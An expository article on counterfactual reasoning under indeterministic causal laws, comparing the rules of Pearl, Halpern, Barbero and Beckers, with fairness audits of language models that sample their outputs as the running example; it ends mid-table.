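# Counterfactuals under indeterministic causal laws, and counterfactual tests of language models that sample their outputs

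## Causal models, counterfactuals and how a language model samples text

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Courts use counterfactuals to ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act, and auditors of automated decisions use them to look for discrimination. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model, a program that generates text in response to an input text called the prompt. One prompt describes an applicant from a certain group, and the model returns a refusal. An auditor would ask whether the model would have approved the loan if the prompt had named another group and otherwise stayed the same.

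Most language models in use compute probabilities for the possible outputs and then pick one at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next. Changing the one word and running the model again therefore doesn't settle the question, as it would if the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt.

Suppose that repeated runs bring approval half the time, whichever group the prompt names. That looks even-handed, but it leaves the question about this applicant open. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives an example with a two-valued prompt and a two-valued output that carries over directly. Perhaps each run has some hidden condition, and in half of all runs the condition leads to approval for either group, while in the other half it leads to refusal for either group. The refused applicant would then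 have met with refusal under any description. Or perhaps the hidden condition favors one group in half of the runs and the other group in the rest, in which case the refused applicant would certainly have got the loan under the other description. Both stories predict 50 percent approval for each group, and no number of fresh runs can tell them apart. (Whether there is any such hidden condition at all is a further question.)

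### Variables, equations and interventions

The standard way to make counterfactuals precise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who built on the systems of equations that econometricians developed in the 1940s. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by four components:

- Exogenous variables stand for background conditions, whose causes lie outside the model.
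- Endogenous variables are the ones whose values the model explains.
- Each endogenous variable has a structural equation, a function that gives its value from the values of its direct causes.
- A probability distribution covers the exogenous variables. All the randomness in the model sits here, because the equations themselves leave nothing to chance.

The causal graph of a model has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If the arrows never form a loop, a full setting of the exogenous variables determines the values of all the others, which can be computed by following the arrows from causes to effects.

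Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use a model small enough to compute by hand. It has three endogenous variables, X, Y and Z, each with its own background variable:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z$$

The three U's are independent, and each has a normal distribution centered on zero. The graph has arrows from X to Y, from X to Z and from Y to Z. Each equation works in one direction only, so changing X changes Y, but not the other way round.

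An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing its usual causal law. To set Y to 3, usually written do(Y = 3), one replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3 and leaves the other two equations alone. This changes Z, because Y is one of its causes, but not X, because no arrow leads from Y back to X.

### Pearl's three steps

Suppose that in a particular case X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2, and we want to know what Z would have been had Y been 3. Pearl's procedure has three steps, traditionally called abduction, action and prediction.

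1. Abduction: infer the background conditions from what happened. The first equation gives $U_X = 1$. The second gives $U_Y = 2 - 1 = 1$. The third gives $U_Z = 2 - 1 - 2 = -1$.
2. Action: intervene, replacing the equation for Y with Y = 3.
3. Prediction: recompute with the background conditions from the first step. X is still 1, and Z comes to 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

So Z would have been 3. The answer is unique for two separate reasons. The equations are functions, so one setting of the background conditions and one intervention yield only one outcome. In this case, the observations also happen to determine the background conditions exactly.

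The observations often don't determine which background conditions held, and then the procedure returns a probability. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) considers a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, where one fair coin determines whether there is oxygen and another determines whether someone strikes a match. Suppose we know only that there is no fire. Three equally likely combinations remain (no oxygen and no match, oxygen alone, match alone). Striking a match would have changed the outcome only in the case of oxygen alone, so the probability that it would have led to a fire is 1/3. The uncertainty is entirely about which background conditions held, because each combination gives a single definite answer.

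That last feature is a substantial assumption. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to it with the example of a patient who received no treatment and did not recover. A standard model has to include background facts that settle whether she would have recovered with treatment, even if the treatment works only some of the time. We can drop the assumption by letting a causal law allow several outcomes. Barbero (2023) does this in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, where a coin toss can land only heads or tails, but the law allows either.

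### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is about association (what can I learn about a disease from a symptom?), the second is about intervention (if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?), and the third is about counterfactuals (I took aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone away without the aspirin?).

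The model with X, Y and Z gives a different answer at each level. Among cases where Y merely turns out to be 3, X averages 1.5 and Z averages 4.5, because a high Y is evidence of a high X. If someone sets Y to 3 in every case, that evidence disappears: X averages 0 and Z averages 3. And in the particular case above, X would have been exactly 1 and Z exactly 3. (Z comes out at 3 both times only because the inferred background values, 1 and −1, cancel.)

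The gaps can matter a lot in practice. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented disease to which a quarter of the population has natural resistance. Resistant people usually show a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug to people with that symptom. Among patients who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who do not, so the drug seems to help. But if everyone took it, 25 percent would survive, and if no one did, 40 percent would. The drug is fatal to people without resistance, and the treated patients did well only because most of them were resistant. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it.

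| Level | Question about the loan model | Figure in the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Among the applications that come in, how often do those from group B succeed? | 74% of those who took the drug survived |
| Doing | If someone rewrites prompts so that they name group B, how often does the model approve? | 25% would survive if everyone took it |
| Imagining | Would this refused application have succeeded had it named group B? | 2% of the untreated dead would have lived with it |

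An experiment can answer the question in the middle row but cannot by itself answer the one below it, because nobody can bring back the dead patients and treat them. Pearl illustrates this with a guessing game in which a player calls a fair coin toss and wins a dollar for a correct call. Either call wins half the time, so an experimenter would conclude that the choice of call doesn't affect the odds. Yet a player who has just won can be sure that the other call would have lost.

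The winner is certain because they know the coin would have landed the same way whatever the call, a fact the win rates do not contain. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the general point that two models can have the same causal graph and give the same results for every intervention, yet give different answers to counterfactual questions. Swapping the group in a thousand prompts to the loan model and counting approvals tests the effect of an intervention. The formal definition of counterfactual fairness depends on the question about the refused applicant, and answering that question also requires some account of what would have stayed the same between the actual run and the imagined one. What could stay the same depends on how the model produces its output.

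### From a prompt to a random text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model generates text. A neural network takes the prompt and the text generated so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate component, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

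The network is deterministic, and only the sampler introduces chance. But each sampled token changes the input to the next step, so an early draw can change the rest of the reply. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. Even if the most likely token had probability 0.45 every time, a run of ten most likely tokens would occur only about once in 2,900 attempts. The output distribution gives the probability of every possible reply to one prompt under one setting of the sampler, and a single reply is one draw from it.

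Those settings change the distribution. The network first computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the formula that turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. Lowering T favors the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose that at the decisive point the next token is "refuse" with probability 0.6, "approve" with 0.3 and "defer" with 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the model behaves, at least approximately, like a fixed function. The loan question then has a definite answer, which we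 can find by running the other prompt.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that temperature never removes a token, although default settings that a user has not changed may do so. Truncation removes unlikely tokens because there are many of them and their probabilities add up. In Aboulalaâ's illustration they hold 3 percent of the total probability, so a reply of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one, which can spoil the rest of the reply. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. A fixed k lets in implausible tokens after "The capital of France is" and may cut off good ones at the start of a story. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) presents top-p truncation as the remedy. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is larger when the model is more uncertain.

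With top-p, the order of truncation and temperature can change which tokens are possible. For the three tokens above, with p = 0.75 and a temperature of 0.5, truncating first keeps "approve", because "refuse" alone has a probability of only 0.6. Applying temperature first raises "refuse" to 0.78, which is enough by itself, so approval becomes impossible. Both orders are in use. Aboulalaâ gives temperature first as the convention, while La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, reports that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, truncates first by default. La Rosa found that reversing the order changed scores on two question-answering benchmarks by at most 4 points at ordinary temperatures. That difference may be negligible for average accuracy, but the order can still determine whether an approval could have happened.

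La Rosa puts typical default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so models normally sample with some randomness. A tester cannot always switch it off. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting that a user sends.

Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a line of length one, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. A random number between zero and one picks a point on the line, and the token whose piece contains that point comes next. The order of the pieces doesn't affect the probabilities, but it can make a large difference to a counterfactual. Suppose the actual prompt gives refusal a probability of 0.55 and approval 0.45, that naming the other group reverses the two figures, and that the random number is the same under both prompts.

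If the sampler always puts approval first, refusal covers 0.45 to 1 under the actual prompt, and approval covers 0 to 0.55 under the other. Only random numbers between 0.45 and 0.55 turn a refusal into an approval, so a refused applicant would have had about an 18 percent chance of success. Many samplers instead put the most likely token first, because top-p has already sorted the tokens by probability. Refusal then covers 0 to 0.55 under the actual prompt and approval covers the same range under the other, so every refused applicant would have got the loan. The output distributions are the same in both cases. This is why Chatzi and colleagues hold that the ordinary generation process determines what a model outputs, but not what it would have output had the prompt been different.

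## Causal laws that allow more than one outcome

A standard causal model has to treat a randomly sampled reply as a function of the prompt and some background variable, such as the sampler's random number. It therefore also has to specify what reply the same number would have produced under every other prompt. An indeterministic law instead allows more than one reply to the same prompt, such as an approval or a refusal.

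The idea of causal laws that allow more than one outcome goes back to a suggestion by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000). The paper gives axioms for counterfactuals in models where every law is a function, so a variable has exactly one value once all the others have theirs. In the closing remarks, Halpern mentioned that a more general approach would let the variable have several possible values. That would suit a coarser description of a system, whose variables don't settle the value. He believed that his results would extend "in a straightforward way", though he had not checked the details. As far as Barbero knows, nobody took up the idea for the next two decades. Barbero wonders whether the word "straightforward" discouraged people, or whether they discovered that the details were not so straightforward.

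Peters and Halpern then introduced a much more general framework in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021). It can express laws with several outcomes, but they designed it for another purpose, and it contains no separate causal laws. Tomasz Wysocki kept closer to the original suggestion in "The underdeterministic framework", which was forthcoming in 2023 and appeared in print in 2026. Barbero worked out the logic in a 2024 conference paper and an extended version published in a journal in 2026. The conference paper partly motivated Beckers's nondeterministic models.

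Causal models with several possible outcomes already existed by 2000, because feedback can produce them even when every law is a function. Halpern gives the example of two variables that copy each other. Both may be 0 or both may be 1, and the equations allow either. It takes a more contrived model to leave the effect of an intervention open in the same way. Suppose we want Y to be able to take either value, 0 or 1, after someone sets X to 0. This is impossible if X and Y are the only variables, since the law for Y would have to return two values for one input. Halpern therefore adds a third variable, Z, and makes each variable 1 exactly when the other two differ. With X set to 0, Y has to equal Z and Z has to equal Y, which leaves two solutions. But a coin toss contains no such loop, and a law that permits two results describes it better.

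### Sets of effects and sets of states

Barbero represents a causal law as a relation between the values of the direct causes and the values of the effect. An equivalent and perhaps easier way to picture such a *relational causal law* is as a function whose output is a set. If the direct causes of Y have the values $pa$, then

$$\mathcal{F}_Y(pa) = \{\text{all the values that } Y \text{ may take, given } pa\}$$

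For a coin that Alice may or may not toss, the law returns {heads, tails} if she tosses it and {in pocket} if she doesn't. An ordinary structural equation is the special case in which every such set has exactly one member. (Barbero also allows empty sets, which mean that the causes leave no value possible. Beckers rules them out, and none of the examples below needs one.)

In an ordinary model, a full description of a case is a single state, with one value for every variable. Barbero generalizes this to a *team*, a set of states that are all compatible with the laws. "Alice tossed the coin" describes a team with two states, one with heads and one with tails, because the law allows either outcome. Adding "and it landed heads" leaves only one state. An intervention can also turn one state into two. Suppose Alice did not toss the coin. Intervening to make her toss it yields one state with heads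 and another with tails, even though we started with a full description of the actual case.

A team may also have several states because of our ignorance. Suppose someone has pressed exactly one of two switches, and we don't know which, so the team has two states. If we imagine a person pressing the left switch, we still have two states: one in which only the left switch is down, and one in which both are. Each starting state leads to a single result, so all the openness comes from not knowing where we started. With Alice's coin, we know where we started. The two kinds of openness look the same in a list of states, which is convenient for the logic but can mislead anyone interpreting the list.

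### A game with two coins

A game from Barbero shows how an intervention works when some laws are relational and some are not. A player holds a coin in each hand. She may toss the left coin, and if it lands heads, she tosses the right one as well. There are four variables, and each is the only direct cause of the next:

$$L \to C_L \to R \to C_R$$

L is 1 if the player tosses the left coin and 0 if she doesn't. $C_L$ is the result, which can be heads, tails or none. R and $C_R$ do the same for the right hand. The laws are:

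| Variable | Law |
|---|---|
| $C_L$ | heads or tails if L = 1; none if L = 0 |
| R | 1 if $C_L$ is heads; 0 otherwise |
| $C_R$ | heads or tails if R = 1; none if R = 0 |

In the actual case the player tossed neither coin, so L and R are 0 and both results are none. We work through the graph to find out what would have happened if she had tossed the left coin.

1. Set L to 1. Any variable that is not downstream of L would keep its actual value, but in this game all the others are downstream.
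2. The law for $C_L$ permits heads and tails, so the one state splits into two.
3. The law for R is an ordinary function. R becomes 1 in the state with heads and 0 in the state with tails.
4. Where R is 1, the right coin may land either way, and that state splits again. Where R is 0, there is no second toss.

Three states remain:

| L | $C_L$ | R | $C_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 | heads |
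| 1 | heads | 1 | tails |
| 1 | tails | 0 | none |

All three results are possible for the right coin, while "none" is no longer possible for the left. Listing whole states gives more information than listing the possible values of each variable separately. Two results for the left coin, two actions of the right hand and three results for the right coin make twelve combinations, but only three of them can occur. So we can be certain that, had the player tossed the left coin, she would have tossed the right one if and only if the left one landed heads. We cannot say how likely each of the three states is. Their probabilities would be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the coins were fair, but the laws do not imply that the coins are fair.

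### Would and might

A *would-counterfactual* is true if the claim in question holds in all the states that are possible after the intervention. A *might-counterfactual* is true if it holds in at least one of them. Halpern already needed both in 2000, because of the models with loops, and wrote them with two kinds of brackets:

$$[X \leftarrow x]\,\varphi \ \text{ (would)} \qquad\qquad \langle X \leftarrow x \rangle\,\varphi \ \text{ (might)}$$

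"Would" and "might" can each be defined in terms of the other, since something might have been true exactly when it is false that it would have been false. When only one state is possible, being true in all possible states is the same as being true in at least one, so "would" and "might" are equivalent. This holds in every loop-free model with ordinary equations once we fix the background conditions, so people who work with such models can usually ignore the distinction.

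In the coin game, the left coin might have landed heads and might have landed tails. But it is false that it would have landed heads, and false that it would have landed tails, although it certainly would have landed one way or the other.

Negated counterfactuals can be ambiguous in English. Suppose an auditor writes that a bank's model "would not have approved" a loan if the prompt had named the other group. This could mean that the model could not have approved the loan, or that approval was not guaranteed, and the difference would probably matter to an applicant. The two readings agree under an ordinary structural equation, which allows only one reply, but if the law permits both approval and refusal, the first reading is false and the second is true.

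### The untreated patient

Relational laws conflict with one of Halpern's axioms, that if we set every variable but one, the last variable has exactly one value. This axiom holds whenever the laws are functions, even in models with loops, but it fails for Alice's coin. Loop-free models with ordinary equations also satisfy a stronger axiom, that every intervention has exactly one outcome, so anything that might happen under an intervention would happen under it.

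Beckers's untreated patient shows what follows when we drop these axioms. Assume that her condition is certain to kill her without treatment, and that with treatment she may or may not recover. X stands for treatment and Y for recovery, and the law for Y returns {0} if X = 0 and {0, 1} if X = 1. In fact she went without treatment and died. Had she received it, she might have recovered, and she might not have. Compare two statements about her:

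$$[X \leftarrow 1]\,(Y = 1 \ \text{or}\ Y = 0)$$

$$[X \leftarrow 1]\,Y = 1 \ \ \text{or}\ \ [X \leftarrow 1]\,Y = 0$$

It is trivially true that, with treatment, the patient would have either recovered or not. But it is false that either she would have recovered with treatment or she would not have recovered with treatment, because neither outcome was certain. The second statement relies on a principle philosophers call conditional excluded middle, which holds that, for any supposition, a given claim either would have been true or would have been false.

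The philosopher David Lewis rejected this principle in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973). On the account that Lewis made famous, as Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, summarizes it, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in all the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Several worlds may tie for closest. Lewis's example concerned two composers, the Frenchman Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? A world with two Italians seems no closer to ours than a world with two Frenchmen, so it is false that he would have been Italian and false that he would not. To insist that one of these claims must be true is to insist on a fact that nothing in our world supplies. The patient's case is similar, with the set of permitted outcomes in place of the set of closest worlds. (The parallel has limits,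 since Halpern also shows that for some models with loops no notion of closeness can reproduce the causal answers.)

A defender of the standard account can reply that the patient must have had some biological feature that settled how she would have responded, so one of the two would-claims is true and we just don't know which. We can always write down a model of this kind, but it commits us to an extra fact about each case. Suppose the law in the loan example permits both approval and refusal, whichever group the prompt names. To replace this law with an ordinary equation that covers every case, we need a background variable with four values: approval for both groups, refusal for both, approval for group A only, and approval for group B only. Exactly one of these must be true of each run of the language model. A refusal under group A rules out two of them, and fresh runs cannot decide between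 the two that remain. Under the relational law there is no such fact, and the complete answer is that the application might have succeeded under the other description and might not have.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, whom Beckers quotes, go further and hold that unique counterfactual outcomes make sense only on "a fully Laplacean view of the universe", in which its present state and the laws of physics determine its future. They were arguing against Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl about how doctors should choose treatments for individual patients, where the same missing facts are a problem. Beckers claims only that, even if the world is deterministic, as it may well be, the facts that determine outcomes need not form variables with the stable functional relationships that structural equations require.

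Beckers has the better argument because it doesn't depend on any view about physics. It also allows a background variable where there is good reason to believe one exists. A language model may be such a case, since its sampler actually uses a random number.

### Why the arrows have to come separately

With deterministic equations, we can work out the causal graph from the laws. If changing X while holding everything else fixed never changes Y, we can remove X from the list of Y's causes. Two of Barbero's examples show why this doesn't work when the laws allow more than one outcome.

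In the first example, Alice may jump, and Bob may toss a coin on a distant planet. Whether or not Alice jumps, the coin may land heads or tails if Bob tosses it, and it stays in his pocket if he doesn't. In fact Alice stood still, and Bob tossed heads. Suppose we include Alice's jump as an input to the law for the coin, and so count it as a direct cause. The coin is then downstream of her jump, so the procedure from the coin game computes the result afresh, and we would have to say that Bob's coin might have landed tails if Alice had jumped. With ordinary equations, an irrelevant input does no harm, because recomputing an unaffected variable returns its old value. Here, recomputing discards the actual result of the toss, so the graph should have no arrow from Alice's jump to the coin.

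In the second example, Bob has two coins and tosses one of them. He chose coin 1, and it landed heads. Both coins can land either way, so his choice is idle in the law in just the same sense as Alice's jump. But this time deleting the arrow gives the wrong answer. The result would no longer be downstream of the choice, and we would have to conclude that coin 2, had he tossed it instead, would certainly have landed heads. Surely it might have landed tails. (Whether we should say the same if we imagine someone making Bob toss coin 1, as he actually did, is a point on which Barbero and Beckers disagree.)

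So an idle input may or may not be a cause, and we cannot tell which from the law. Barbero and Beckers both conclude that a model has to list the direct causes of each variable separately. According to Beckers, Wysocki keeps the older practice of counting one variable as a direct cause of another only if changing it can change the set of possible effects. Beckers objects that a cause can change the probability of an outcome without making it possible or impossible. If coin 2 landed heads nine times out of ten, Bob's choice would matter to the result, even though the set of possible results would be the same for both coins.

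Language models that sample without truncation are an extreme case of this. Every token keeps some probability, so any sequence of tokens up to the length limit is a possible reply to any prompt. Since changing the prompt doesn't change the set of possible replies, the prompt would not be a direct cause of the reply by Wysocki's definition.

Wysocki's framework also differs from the others in that its counterfactuals concern what a whole model permits after an intervention, as Beckers notes, and do not start from one actual case. This makes it less suited to questions about a particular patient or applicant. Barbero says relational teams are somewhat more general than Wysocki's framework because they can include dependencies among variables whose causes lie outside the model, such as the fact that someone pressed exactly one of the two switches.

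### Laws without probabilities

Some causal laws give only a set of possible outcomes, often because nobody has the probabilities. One of Barbero's examples is the law that a cannonball fired at a certain angle will fall within a certain range. This law leaves out the wind, and a gunner can know the limits of the range without knowing how often the ball lands in any part of it. Another example is a silver atom that passes through a Stern-Gerlach apparatus, a device whose magnetic field splits a beam of atoms in two. The atom will hit one of two areas on a screen, and many physicists believe that no further fact determines which. The cannonball law allows more than one outcome because it omits relevant facts, and the law about the atom may do so because nature itself is indeterministic, but both laws have the same form. Barbero adds, citing Wysocki, that for some phenomena it may be mathematically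 impossible to assign a probability distribution.

Beckers offers a different reason, which is that we should understand the logic of counterfactuals before we attach probabilities to them.

The drawback is that a set of possible outcomes doesn't include their probabilities. The claim that the model might have approved the loan is true whether the probability of approval was one in a million or close to one. When a language model samples without truncation, almost every might-claim about the wording of its reply is true and almost every would-claim is false, so the qualitative logic provides very little information. Truncation makes it more informative, because if "approve" is outside the permitted set at the decisive point, the claim that the model might have chosen it there is false.

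### Models without equations

Peters and Halpern went well beyond relational laws because they were interested in systems with infinitely many variables, not because of chance. In an endless chain where $X_1$ copies $X_2$, $X_2$ copies $X_3$, and so on, every law is a function and there is no loop, but the variables can still all be 0 or all be 1. Systems that change continuously over time raise the same difficulty, because no moment comes immediately before another.

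Their remedy was to give up equations. A *generalized structural equation model* assigns a set of outcomes directly to each combination of background conditions and intervention:

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{background conditions},\ \text{intervention}) = \text{a set of outcomes}$$

The only constraint is that a variable must have the value the intervention gives it. We could put the coin game into this form by listing the three states under the intervention L = 1. Relational laws are a special case of this form.

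Generalized models can also describe situations that no set of equations for the same variables can. In an example from Peters and Halpern, Suzy plays a game with two shells, one of which hides a dollar. She turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. She wins the dollar if she picks the first shell and nothing if she picks the second. Both shells end up turned over either way, so her winnings depend on which intervention took place, and no equation can compute them from the positions of the shells. An ordinary model can describe the game only with an extra variable for Suzy's choice.

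This freedom has serious drawbacks. Generalized models do not generally have a causal graph, so tools that rely on one do not apply. They also need not satisfy several axioms, of which *composition* is probably the most important. Suppose that if a doctor treats a patient, the drug might reach the patient's bloodstream and she might then recover. If the doctor treats her and also makes sure that the drug reaches her bloodstream, recovery should still be possible, because the second intervention only forces something that could have happened under the first. Recovery is still possible under relational laws, but a generalized model lists the outcomes of each intervention separately, so the modeler may list only death for the second.

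*Reversibility* also fails. This is the principle that if setting W to w might result in Y being y, and setting Y to y might result in W being w, with all other variables the same in both cases, then this combination of values was possible without either intervention.

The table compares three kinds of model. Its middle column follows Beckers's results for loop-free models without empty sets.

| Principle | Ordinary equations, no loops | Relational laws | Generalized models |
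|---|---|---|---|
| A variable takes the value to which we set it | holds | holds | holds |
| Composition | holds | holds | can fail |
| Reversibility | holds | holds | can fail |
| At least one outcome | holds | holds | can fail |
| At most one outcome | holds | can fail | can fail |

In this comparison, adopting relational laws requires dropping only the principle that caused the trouble. They seem the better choice when the problem is randomness in a few variables.

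In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, Halpern and Peters (2021) give a basic set of axioms that covers all generalized models, and show that adding back the lost axioms restores particular properties, such as unique outcomes. If a model has finitely many variables and values, permits every intervention and satisfies all the axioms for ordinary equations, then some system of ordinary equations is equivalent to it. The shell game also satisfies those axioms, but it permits only two interventions, so this result does not apply to it.

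Beckers points out another limitation, which affects questions about a particular case. The logic of generalized models evaluates a counterfactual given the background conditions, and cannot also take into account what actually happened. This makes no difference under ordinary loop-free equations, because the background conditions determine what happened. But when the laws permit several outcomes, two patients with the same background conditions can receive the same treatment and fare differently, and this logic must still give the same answers about both.

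## Whether the actual outcome carries over to the counterfactual case

Suppose Alice tossed a coin and it landed heads. We can ask whether it would have landed heads if she had tossed it, even though she did. The answer depends on whether we count the actual result among the facts of the case, a choice that anyone who applies counterfactuals to chance events has to make. If we count it, the coin would have landed heads. If we instead apply the law for the coin afresh, it might have landed tails, because the law allows either result.

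Relational laws allow a set of effects for the same causes, so we have to decide which facts about the actual case stay fixed. With ordinary equations we don't have to decide, because recomputing a variable from unchanged causes returns the value it already had. Halpern, Barbero and Beckers give three different rules for what to keep fixed.

### Three rules for what stays fixed

Halpern's rule fixes only the exogenous variables, the background conditions whose causes lie outside the model. Any state that fits those conditions, the intervention and the remaining laws is then possible. Halpern stated the rule for laws that are functions. In a loop-free model with such laws, the background conditions determine everything else, so nothing more needs to be fixed. But the background conditions don't determine a random result.

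Barbero's rule also holds fixed every variable that is not downstream of the intervention, because an intervention on a variable can affect only that variable's descendants in the graph. Halpern and Pass (2025) state this principle for ordinary causal models in *Causality Without Causal Models*. Barbero and a colleague first adopted the restriction for models with loops, where Halpern's rule can let an intervention change a variable to which no arrow leads. The two rules always agree in loop-free models with ordinary equations. Barbero credits Beckers with noticing that they can differ when the laws are relational, even without loops.

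Beckers's rule goes further and fixes the result of any mechanism whose direct causes keep their actual values. He calls the operation behind it the *actualized refinement* of a model. Suppose that the direct causes of Y actually had the values $pa$, and that Y actually had the value $y$. We replace the law for Y with

$$\mathcal{F}^{\text{refined}}_Y(pa') = \begin{cases} \{y\} & \text{if } pa' = pa \\ \mathcal{F}_Y(pa') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

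and do the same for every other variable that has a law. Only then do we intervene and compute the possible outcomes. For Alice's coin, the refined law returns only {heads} if she tosses it and, as before, {in pocket} if she doesn't.

The refinement serves the same purpose as abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps, but we learn much less from it. In Pearl's method, the background conditions we infer also determine what would have happened if the causes had been different. In Beckers's, we learn only that the actual causes had their actual effects. For example, the law for the patient's recovery already made it certain that she would die if untreated, so the refinement leaves that law unchanged.

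Beckers shows that his rule also preserves everything that is not downstream of the intervention. So moving from Halpern's rule to Barbero's and then to Beckers's can remove possible outcomes but never adds any.

### The same cases under each rule

In Barbero's example of the two planets, Alice stood still while Bob, far away, tossed a coin that landed heads. Suppose the graph correctly has no arrow from her jump to his coin. If someone had made Alice jump, the coin might have landed tails under Halpern's rule, because we keep the fact that Bob tossed it but apply the law for the result again, regardless of the missing arrow. The coin would still have landed heads under Barbero's rule, because it is not downstream of the jump, and under Beckers's rule, because its only direct cause, Bob's toss, is unchanged.

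Barbero has a more abstract example with four variables that can each be 0 or 1. X is the only direct cause of Y, which copies it. A is the only direct cause of B, which may be 0 or 1 whatever the value of A. No arrow connects one pair to the other:

$$X \to Y \qquad\qquad A \to B$$

Suppose all four are 0 and someone sets X to 0, the value it already has. Under Barbero's rule and Beckers's, everything stays as it was. Under Halpern's rule, B might now be 1, although the intervention changed nothing and X is not connected to B. Halpern's rule also implies that B might have been 1 if nobody had intervened at all, which is hard to accept as a statement about this particular case, in which B was 0.

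So far Barbero and Beckers agree, but they disagree about Alice's own coin. If someone had made Alice toss it, as she did anyway, the result would be downstream of the intervention, so under Barbero's rule it might have been tails. Under Beckers's rule it would have been heads, because the coin's direct cause has the same value as before. For Bob's second coin, which he left in his pocket when he tossed the first, all three rules allow either heads or tails.

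| Actual case | Intervention | Halpern | Barbero | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice stands still; Bob tosses heads | Alice jumps | heads or tails | heads | heads |
| X, Y, A and B are all 0 | X is set to 0 | B is 0 or 1 | B is 0 | B is 0 |
| Alice tosses heads | Alice tosses | heads or tails | heads or tails | heads |
| Bob tosses coin 1 and gets heads | Bob tosses coin 2 | heads or tails | heads or tails | heads or tails |

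The two rules also disagree when the supposition is false, as it is in most counterfactual questions people ask. In another of Barbero's examples, an arbiter chooses a coin and Bob tosses it. We can modify the example so that the arbiter chooses by drawing one of three tickets, where tickets 1 and 2 stand for coin 1 and ticket 3 stands for coin 2. The arbiter drew ticket 1, Bob tossed coin 1, and it landed heads. Under Barbero's rule, the coin might have landed tails if the arbiter had drawn ticket 2, because the result of the toss is causally downstream of the ticket. Under Beckers's rule, it would still have landed heads, because Bob would have tossed coin 1 with either ticket.

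This last answer assumes that nothing else about the toss would have been different. If ticket 2 lay at the bottom of the box and Bob would have tossed a minute later, the time of the toss may be another direct cause of the result. The model should then include the time, and Beckers's rule would allow tails as well. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) restricts the latest version of his theory to *causally complete* models, which include every cause that bears on their variables. He grants that such a model may be very hard to find in practice. The important exceptions are systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

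### Composition and consistency

We can also compare the rules by the general principles that they satisfy. One of them is composition. It has a weak form about what might happen, which the previous section illustrated with a doctor and a drug, and a strong form about what would happen:

$$\langle X \leftarrow x \rangle (W = w \text{ and } \varphi) \;\Rightarrow\; \langle X \leftarrow x,\, W \leftarrow w \rangle\, \varphi \qquad \text{(weak)}$$

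$$[X \leftarrow x] (W = w \text{ and } \varphi) \;\Rightarrow\; [X \leftarrow x,\, W \leftarrow w]\, \varphi \qquad \text{(strong)}$$

Suppose that after we set X to x, W might be w while some claim φ is true. Weak composition then requires that φ might still be true if we set X to x and W to w. Strong composition is the same principle with "would" in place of "might". When every intervention has exactly one outcome, the two forms are equivalent.

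All three rules satisfy weak composition, but strong composition fails under Barbero's, as the two-planets example shows. Had Alice jumped, Bob would have tossed his coin and it would have landed heads. But had Alice jumped and someone also made Bob toss his coin, it might have landed tails. Forcing the toss, even though Bob would have made it anyway, puts the coin downstream of an intervention, so its result is no longer fixed. Weak composition still holds because forcing another variable can only shorten the list of facts that Barbero's rule keeps fixed, so whatever was possible before remains possible.

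Strong composition holds under Beckers's rule, because if W would have been w anyway, forcing it to be w doesn't change the inputs to the other mechanisms. It also holds under Halpern's rule, but for a less attractive reason. A counterexample would need a claim such as "Bob's coin would have landed heads" to be true, and under Halpern's rule that claim is false even if nobody intervenes.

A closely related principle is *consistency*. If X was x and Y was y, then setting X to x gives y:

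$$X = x \text{ and } Y = y \;\Rightarrow\; [X \leftarrow x]\, Y = y$$

Consistency follows from strong composition if we also assume that, without any intervention, the actual case is the only possible one. That assumption fails under Halpern's rule, and strong composition fails under Barbero's, so only Beckers's rule satisfies consistency.

| Principle, for one fully described case | Halpern | Barbero | Beckers |
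|---|---|---|---|
| Weak composition | holds | holds | holds |
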